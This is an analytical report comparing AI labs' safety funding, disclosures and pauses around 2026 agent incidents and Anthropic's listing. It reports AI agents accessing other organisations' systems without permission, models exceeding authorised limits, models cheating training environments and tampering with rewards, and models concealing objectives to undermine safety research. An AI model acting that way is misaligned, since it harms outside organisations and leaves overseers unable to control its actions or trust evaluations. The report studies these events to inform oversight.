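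The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Each has roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The pledge reduces what a founder would personally gain from a rushed launch, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high share price.

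The founders' special share begins to wind down once two or fewer founders, or their successors, remain in the company that holds it, according to The Indian Express. Once the share is gone, the board will split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which would make a hostile takeover slower. The Trust would then be the main guardian of Anthropic's mission, and nobody can know today who its trustees will be.

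### What Anthropic told investors about safety

According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's draft prospectus acknowledged that safety research has unclear returns and competes with model development for resources, but also described a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". Both can be true, because a safety method may make Claude more attractive to customers even though the chips used to test it can't train the next model at the same time.

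Anthropic also told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express. On such a schedule, one long investigation can delay several launches. Researchers who spend a year studying one model may also find that customers have stopped using it before the study is finished.

Anthropic's plan for growth adds to the difficulty. Mowshowitz reads the company's main strategy as using AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to competitors if it fails. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) quotes the company's warning that progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

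In its public filing of October, Anthropic warned that its models increasingly do safety research themselves, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic acknowledged that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If that ability declines, Anthropic might need to spend a growing share of its resources on safety just to know as much about its models as it does now.

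Companies have a legal reason to list every danger in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over any they leave out. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. The warnings about extinction therefore don't prove much about how Anthropic will behave. The statements about compute and releases are more informative because they describe choices its managers already make. David Hsu of the Wharton School objected that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

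### What the stock-market listing may change

In September Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, a day before it set a price range for its shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted organisations. The timing fits what the company had told investors about the need for frequent releases, but it doesn't show that Anthropic cut any tests short.

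Hindustan Times reports that on 19 November, the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe and will stay under human control. The promise sounds stronger than version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy because it makes no exception for competitors. It also seems hard to reconcile with the prospectus, in which Mowshowitz found that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei did not name a test that a model must pass or anyone outside the company who could enforce the promise.

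The listing has greatly reduced Anthropic's funding risk, but the company now has a share price that can fall on any trading day. At Anthropic's first-day market value of about $2 trillion, a 5% fall after a delayed launch would erase about $100 billion. The company would lose no cash, but its employees' savings would shrink.

Quarterly results may add some pressure on safety spending. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after spending $5 billion on short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The middle estimate of its safety spending is roughly $220 million a quarter, which is only 1.3% of its third-quarter revenue but about two-fifths of the loss. A manager trying to return to profit could be tempted to cut the safety budget, although cutting short-term compute would save far more.

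Staff departures will probably be the earliest sign of any change. Bernstein found that skilled inventors tended to leave after their firms went public. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. For many researchers, that wait ends around mid-May 2027, when they will be able to sell their remaining shares and leave.

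## What each company gave up after the agent incidents of 2026

During tests or training in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accessed other organisations' computer systems without permission. Each company then had to decide how much valuable work to stop while it looked for the cause.

The companies had some warning. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a study that METR conducted with help from all four and published in May concluded that AI models at each company could already start "minimal rogue deployments" in pursuit of their own goals.

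### OpenAI

OpenAI had the most serious incident. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage of it. OpenAI disclosed its role before the end of the month.

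OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using the internet in its research clusters, then reopened the work job by job. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and paused its largest planned training run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI also took these steps because early evidence suggested that its Astra model might reach the critical level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework, so it is hard to say how much the company would have stopped for the incident alone.

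OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no amount. The company's new monitoring will continue after the pause, and it needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. If the monitored agents need 10,000 chips, the monitors need about 2,000 more.

Helen Toner, who lost her seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She thought companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than agree on a fixed delay. Axios doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic would always take that time under market pressure.

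A second pause followed within weeks. Press Trust of India reported that a research model got limited internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted at most 11 days. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had also found weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

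OpenAI's biggest commercial sacrifice was probably the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By December Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have lost only a couple of months of sales from an improved model.

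In November, California sued OpenAI. The state alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these claims.

### Anthropic

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to check its tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model.

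Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal tests. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models. By the end of August it had resumed outside testing and most training, but some environments were still paused, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

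Anthropic's other well-known sacrifices came before the July disclosures. In early April it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had returned to normal by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes these moves alongside the later pauses, which makes the moves look like a response to the incidents, but Fortune (2026) dates them to April. The earlier date arguably reflects better on Anthropic, since the company gave up product work before it faced public criticism.

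In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and put them back into use only after repairs. In February it had thrown away three days of training on one model after seeing signs of such cheating.

The prospectus discloses a longer delay, in which Anthropic postponed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology from theft, according to The Indian Express (2026). The delay was separate from the incidents, and it also served Anthropic's commercial interests, because a thief could sell or copy the model.

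A delay probably costs Anthropic far more in lost revenue than in staff time. At $1 million a year each, 150 engineers would cost $37.5 million for three months. Anthropic took in about $5.6 billion a month between July and September. If a new model would have raised that by 10%, releasing it a month late would cost $560 million in revenue, about 15 times the cost of the engineers. A delay at the start of training doesn't always delay the release by the same amount, so the lost revenue could be much lower.

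Anthropic has been slower to give up revenue from customers who break its rules. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be violating its policies or commercial terms. Investigating before banning protects innocent customers, but Anthropic keeps earning from customers while it investigates them, so it makes more money when investigations take longer.

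### Google and Meta

In May, one of Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems during a test run by the security firm Irregular. Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google confirmed the incident on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google was by then one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse.

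Google said it had no need to tell the public because the model had stopped each intrusion and done no harm. Its security chief, Heather Adkins, said that "the model acted appropriately". Jack Cable, who runs the AI security start-up Corridor, objected that models were going out of bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks. A spokesperson said in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* that Google had notified the authorities. Google does not appear to have announced a pause in training or testing, or a delay to any release, because of the incident.

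Meta disclosed its own case, also linked to an Irregular test, before Google did. It said its model had not escaped a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta also delayed a Muse launch by months. In September, Mark Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, but it is unclear whether the incident contributed to it.

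| Company | Time until disclosure | Work stopped | Duration | Release or revenue affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Under three weeks | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Research delays of unknown cost |
| OpenAI, September | About five days | Training of its most capable models | At most 11 days | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved after separate internal tests |
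| Anthropic | Up to four months after the first test, but within weeks of starting to check | Outside cyber tests; riskier training environments | Several weeks | No release publicly linked to the pauses; separate delay of over a month to a new model's training |
| Meta | Not clear | No pause announced | Months, for one launch | A Muse model |
| Google | About four months after the incident, seven weeks after Irregular's warning | No pause announced | None known | None known |

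### Letting outsiders in

Companies had mostly let outsiders test models only shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine training, internal use and the company's own monitoring.

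In September Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. By December Anthropic had largely kept this promise with one evaluator, METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

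METR published its first report under this arrangement on 5 November, about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that this material could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check the evidence.

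Among Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has less freedom because it needs the company's permission to publish. Accenture, a consultancy, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company.

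OpenAI's pilot programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Its four assessors have different tasks and different access:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
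- Transluce, an AI research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, the interpretability start-up, will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to speak to employees. OpenAI must approve the employees Apollo talks to, although Apollo can ask for others. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

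Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's original promise "just an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that the industry had no standard for this work and that it expected to deepen access over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company had chosen credible assessors for valuable work but had not met Altman's commitment.

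The pilot is still a large improvement on the first outside inquiry after the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days on site for that inquiry, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), for a total of 18 working days. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days if they work full time for four months.

Google and Meta signed the voluntary White House accord on independent evaluation in September, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Neither parent company seems to have announced embedded evaluators by December.

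### Who wanted to slow down

In the summer, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more coordination on the pace of development. In September Amodei went further and called for government regulation and a broader, industry-wide slowdown. Altman endorsed his call. But Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also argued that companies would pace themselves safely, while Zuckerberg said that labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers, as Ghaffary reported.

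Demis Hassabis described the incidents in October as early warnings. He thought the attacks were not serious because current systems were too weak, but that worse attacks could come within a year or two unless companies and governments did more. He wanted an international standards body flexible enough not to stifle innovation, according to Qubit's *A Google európai kutatóknak is elérhetővé teszi a legfejlettebb tudományos AI-modelljeit*, citing a Reuters report.

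Amodei's position was the most demanding, but a call for everyone to slow down does not require a company to give up anything until its competitors agree. By December no shared mechanism for slowing development appeared to be operating, and each company still set its own pace, much as Altman had proposed.

### Whether funding explains the difference

The investor-funded labs made larger visible sacrifices than the labs with profitable parent companies. OpenAI's decision to stop some training is little evidence that funding made the difference, though, because almost any company in its position would have done the same. Its agents had attacked another company, and it was finding so many other cases that it eventually had to notify more than 100 organisations.

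Anthropic and Google make a fairer comparison, because similar faults at the same testing firm, Irregular, affected both. Irregular notified all the affected labs in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July and stopped some work, while Google said nothing publicly for seven more weeks and announced no pause. Google can argue that its model stopped when it should have, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued after suspecting that its target was real. If that account is accurate, Google had less to fix. Google may also have changed its tests or training without announcing it.

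The companies' commercial positions could explain some of the difference in disclosure. Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company and was preparing to list its shares, so hiding the incidents could have driven away customers and exposed it to lawsuits from new shareholders. Three intrusions that caused no reported harm mattered very little to Alphabet compared with its advertising business.

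Google was also behind schedule with Gemini 3.5 Pro, and a company trying to catch up has more to lose from another delay. OpenAI had just begun releasing GPT-6 Astra when it shelved the next version, so its customers already had a new model to buy. This explanation doesn't fit Meta well, because Meta was also trying to catch up and still delayed a launch.

Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for its caution. The company disclosed the suspended tests and the delayed training run in its prospectus, then sold its shares above the expected price range. But that was during a boom in demand for AI shares, and investors would be much less likely to tolerate a longer pause in a weak market.

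These pauses mostly made time for security, monitoring and repairing training environments. This work is closer to release safety than to long-horizon research, and it can compete with that research for people. Anthropic's security drive in April took priority over other work, including research where necessary. OpenAI moved safety and alignment experiments to its new secure systems first, which shows some regard for them when usable computing power was scarce. But its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left shortly before it announced the first pause, and it dismissed three safety researchers around the time the second ended.

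Anthropic also produced some research that may be useful for longer, because researchers could use it to study future systems. It trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat, to test whether minor dishonesty in training leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards, while the models Anthropic sells did not misbehave to the same degree. However, Anthropic had an urgent reason to run the experiment that summer and might not have given it the chips otherwise.

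## Whether leaders' beliefs explain more than funding

How a company treats its safety researchers may depend more on what its leaders believe than on who pays for the research. A chief executive who thinks AI could wipe out humanity has a reason to pay for alignment research whether the money comes from advertisers or investors, while one who thinks the danger is imaginary will probably spend the money on something else.

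If funding explains how companies treat safety research, Google should treat it much as Meta does, since advertising funds both companies. Anthropic should also resemble xAI as it was before it joined SpaceX, since investors funded both. If leaders' beliefs explain it instead, companies whose leaders are equally worried about AI should treat it similarly, whoever funds them.

### What the leaders have said

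| Source of money | Leaders who have warned of catastrophe | Leaders who have dismissed the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A parent company | Google DeepMind; xAI since February 2026 | Meta, at least until 2025 |
| Investors | OpenAI; Anthropic; xAI until February 2026 | None of the five |

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun of Meta did not. Several of these men had stated their views publicly years before.

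| Leader | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011: called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" | May 2023: signed the extinction statement |
| Demis Hassabis | May 2023: signed the extinction statement | July 2025: called the chance of catastrophe "non-zero" |
| Mark Zuckerberg | July 2017: called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible" | July 2025: wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" |
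| Yann LeCun | June 2023: called fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" | 2024: dismissed the threat to humanity again |
| Sam Altman | February 2015: wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | May 2023: signed the extinction statement |
| Dario Amodei | May 2023: signed the extinction statement | September 2025: put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% |
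| Elon Musk | August 2014: said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons | March 2023: signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |

Musk also acted on his fears with his own money. He invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and in 2015 he helped found and fund OpenAI. But he registered xAI as a company the same month he signed the letter calling for a pause.

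None of the five companies is an investor-funded lab with sceptical leaders. The closest example outside the five is probably Mistral, a French company whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence. Mistral came last in the 2026 safety index, which fits the belief explanation, but it is also much smaller than the American labs.

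### Google and Meta

DeepMind has kept an alignment team for years, while Meta never built anything comparable. Funding doesn't easily explain the difference, because advertising paid for both companies' research throughout.

Their responsible AI teams had much more similar histories, since both companies broke up groups that looked for present harms in their products. A leader's fear of catastrophe would not have protected those groups, because they worked on other problems. The pressures of running a large company with products to launch may therefore explain why both companies broke up these teams, while leaders' beliefs do more to explain why only one company has a long-horizon programme.

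Google deserves some credit for funding DeepMind's safety work for so long, but DeepMind was interested in safety before Google bought it. Legg gave his warning in 2011, three years before the sale. Facebook also held talks in 2013 about buying DeepMind, according to The Information. If those talks had succeeded, Meta might now own the best-known alignment team at any parent-funded lab.

### Anthropic and xAI before the merger

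The contrast between Anthropic and xAI is even sharper, and it is hard to explain by either funding or leaders' beliefs. Investors funded both companies, and both had founders who had warned about AI for years. Yet an informal survey in 2025 counted about 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, while xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of that year, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The xAI team was supposed to prevent major harms, such as customers using the company's chatbot, Grok, to build cyberweapons.

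xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. It published a model card in August. In September it dismissed an engineer, Devin Kim, who says that he had repeatedly told his supervisors they were neglecting safety and was about to give a presentation on the subject to the company's leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he is suing the company. His claims remain allegations.

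Musk spent much of 2025 trying to make Grok more popular. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, he championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Safety staff at X, the social network that had merged with xAI that March, warned managers that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to tell.

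In December xAI gave everyone with an X account access to Grok's image editor. Over the next few weeks people used it to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared undressed. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December.

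The safety team's small size can't fully explain this, because the staff at X had already identified the danger and managers ignored them. Managers might also have ignored a larger team if it had no more influence.

Musk's stated beliefs may explain why he saw little need for a safety team. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. Anyone who accepts this argument can try to make AI safe by making it curious and truthful, and may think that researchers who restrict its answers are making it less truthful. A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. The source is anonymous and clearly unhappy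 with the company, but the account is consistent with Musk's earlier public statements.

Amodei shares the fear but expects research to reduce the danger, so he has a reason to hire researchers. We can predict fairly little about what a leader will fund from how dangerous he thinks AI is, unless we also know what he thinks would help.

### xAI joins SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the two companies as "under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both before and after the deal. Because the merger changed who paid for xAI but not who ran it, it is a useful test of whether funding matters by itself.

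| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Investors | SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026 |
| Person in control | Musk | Musk |
| Safety staff | Two or three for most of 2025 | No published count; former employees said the team had gone |
| Safety framework | Versions of August and December 2025 | Version of June 2026 |
| Place in the safety index | Fourth | Seventh |

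xAI was losing its safety leaders before SpaceX bought it. A small group of senior staff oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced their departures in early December 2025. After the image scandal the company advertised new safety jobs, including one for building systems to detect abuse, spam and threats to children. Then on 10 February Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, also left. Half of the 12 founders had gone by then, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

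Former employees told The Verge that xAI had disbanded its safety team and kept only basic filters, such as those for images of child abuse. World Journal's *馬斯克合併xAI與SpaceX 引發離職潮 前員工曝內部2亂象*, which summarises their accounts, adds that Musk's plan for the merged company had four divisions and no visible safety unit. The job adverts don't contradict these accounts, because the company could have been trying to replace safety staff who had left.

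The deal itself may have led some employees to leave xAI. The company's shareholders received SpaceX shares worth about $250 billion, and some employees used the money to start their own companies.

xAI's written rules became more detailed while its safety staff were leaving. Its August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control, but committed the company to very little, since it described thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" (xAI, 2025). In the December version, xAI said it complied with California's new law on frontier AI (xAI, 2025). The June 2026 version sorted dangerous behaviour into three categories: how easily people can abuse the model, whether it has worrying tendencies such as deceiving its users, and whether it has skills, such as hacking, that can be used for good or harm (xAI, 2026). It also adopted terms from the European Union's code of practice for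 AI developers.

These revisions look more like a response to regulators than to the new owner, since the company had adapted its framework to Californian law before the merger. A published framework is also weak evidence of a leader's concern, because METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have one, including all five companies compared here.

Belonging to SpaceX doesn't seem to have improved xAI's safety work, but SpaceX wasn't a rich parent. Including xAI, it lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 it lost another $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion. The merger is good evidence that a new source of money needn't change a lab whose leader stays the same, but it is little evidence of what Musk would do with a parent as profitable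 as Alphabet.

### Three other changes

Google DeepMind got a new leader in August 2026, while its funding source stayed the same. Hassabis, who wrote that artificial general intelligence felt "close at hand", gave up daily control to concentrate on long-term strategy and science. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that the lab would "double down" on Gemini, frontier research and products, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. Kavukcuoglu appears to have said far less than Hassabis in public about catastrophic risk. Hassabis may now have less say over how DeepMind's researchers address the dangers of AI, though he may have more time to warn people about them.

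The responsibility team left DeepMind within weeks of the change of leader, while the alignment team apparently stayed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the reshuffle followed delayed models and prominent departures. Commercial pressure could therefore have caused both the change of leader and the responsibility team's departure. The alignment researchers had also moved closer to Gemini before August, when Hassabis was still in charge.

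Alexandr Wang took over Meta's AI units in June 2025. Three months earlier, he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that treated the loss of human control over AI as a serious danger, so he held this view before he had any reason to improve Meta's reputation. Meta's safety framework and reporting expanded under him, and the company rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

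Advertising still paid for Meta's research, so the improvement supports the view that leaders' beliefs explain more than funding does. But California's new law may account for part of the improvement, and Meta still has no visible long-horizon programme.

Anthropic's funding changed while its leaders stayed the same. It dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when it still relied heavily on investors. After earning an operating profit from customers in the second quarter, it paused some training and later let in outside evaluators. This roughly fits the idea that a lab keeps its commitments better when its money comes from customers rather than investors, but the summer's intrusions explain the pauses better, and the profit had turned into a loss by the third quarter. Safety's share of its compute was 6% in July, but there is no earlier measurement to compare this with.

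### Who can act on a belief

A leader's concern can protect a research budget only if the leader has power over it. In 2025 Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of its shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together had slightly more than half the votes at Alphabet. Musk had 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX before it went public.

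At Meta, Zuckerberg's views on AI risk matter far more than LeCun's, because Zuckerberg holds a controlling share of the votes and nobody at the company can overrule him. LeCun was the more famous sceptic, but he had no such votes, and his reputation didn't save his own laboratory from cuts. If Zuckerberg changed his mind, he could commit Meta to decades of alignment research.

Hassabis was in a weaker position at Google even when he ran DeepMind. Google's managers gave him his power and could take it back, and they answered to a board that Page and Brin could replace. Page may not share Hassabis's fears. Musk has said Page once called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital minds, though this is only Musk's account of the argument.

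A simple formula shows how much control matters. Suppose the head of a lab wants to give safety research a share h of the lab's compute, the parent company wants to give it a share p, and c is the proportion of such disagreements that the head wins. On average, safety research receives

c × h + (1 − c) × p

If the lab's head wants 10% of compute to go to safety research, the parent company wants 2%, and the head wins three-quarters of the time, safety research gets 8% on average. If the head starts winning only a quarter of the time, the share falls to 4%, so the researchers lose half their compute even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger. Replacing the head with someone who agrees with the parent would lower the share to 2%.

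For a founder with secure control, c is close to 1. Musk has that control at SpaceX, and Anthropic's founders have something close to it through their special share. Both companies therefore probably have roughly the safety programmes their founders wanted, which is a large part of why they differ so much. OpenAI is harder to describe this way because its Foundation has the formal power to dismiss Altman, but staff and investors defeated the last board that tried.

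Secure control also makes it harder for anyone to correct a leader who is wrong. At SpaceX, holders of the shares with ten votes each elect most of the board, and Musk owns most of those shares. The company can also claim exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large public pension funds, objected that the voting terms came with limits on shareholders' ability to sue (CII, 2026).

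Some investors heard about xAI's safety record before SpaceX's flotation but could do little about it. In May 2026, former employees of AI companies and a new non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, wrote to investors about "unpriced risks" from xAI, according to Encode, an AI policy group. SOC Investment Group complained separately that SpaceX's filing had left out Musk's remark in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", as Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports. SpaceX sold its shares without difficulty. Investors who shared these concerns could have refused to buy, but they could not have bought enough votes to make Musk hire a safety team.

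### How far five companies can take the argument

Five companies are too few for a statistical test. Even if the two parent-funded companies had come last in the index, that would happen by chance one time in ten, since five companies form ten possible pairs. Meta is the only company on the sceptical side, and any one company would come last by chance one time in five.

How unimportant funding looks in the index scores depends largely on one unusual company, xAI. When xAI counts as an investor-funded lab, the average scores for the two kinds of funding differ by only 0.2 grade points, while the companies with worried leaders score 0.6 points higher than Meta. Without xAI, the gaps grow to 0.8 points for funding and 1.0 for beliefs, too close to tell whether funding or beliefs explains the scores better.

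Beliefs can also influence which kind of funding a founder gets. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who has spent years financing work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried also gave money to AI safety, invested about $500 million in the company the following year. Investors like these may have backed Anthropic because of what its founders believed. DeepMind's founders negotiated safety terms before accepting Google's money. A correlation between one kind of funding and good safety research may therefore exist only because founders who worried about safety preferred that funding.

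Leaders also may not mean what they say. Warnings about powerful AI can attract recruits, flatter investors or encourage regulation that burdens smaller rivals. Dismissing the danger is just as convenient for a company that wants to give its models away. Older statements are somewhat more credible, since Altman wrote his ten months before OpenAI existed and Musk made his almost nine years before he registered xAI. Age doesn't settle whether a leader was sincere, though, because Musk's warning is one of the oldest and his safety team was the smallest.

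A leader's worry about AI safety can't explain why he funds safety research if the funding is how we judge whether he is worried. Evidence from before a leader ran a company avoids most of this circularity. Such evidence includes Wang's paper and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a well-known 2016 paper that Amodei helped write when he worked at Google.

Competition may also matter more than either funding or beliefs. Meta and xAI both had small safety efforts in 2025, and both were trying to catch up with stronger rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead, so they could perhaps be more cautious without falling behind. This would explain much of the pattern, but not why Meta had no sizeable alignment team in the years before ChatGPT, when the race was much slower and DeepMind already had one.

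The comparison can still disprove some confident claims, because one clear exception is enough to disprove a rule. DeepMind is a counterexample to the claim that a large advertising company won't support alignment research for long. xAI shows that neither investors' money nor a founder's warnings guarantee a working safety team. Weaker evidence suggests that safety research is more likely to last when leaders think it will reduce the danger and have enough control to keep funding it.

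DeepMind will provide the next good test. If its alignment team keeps its staff and chips through 2027 under a leader less known for worrying about catastrophe, then the team depended less on Hassabis than the belief explanation implies.
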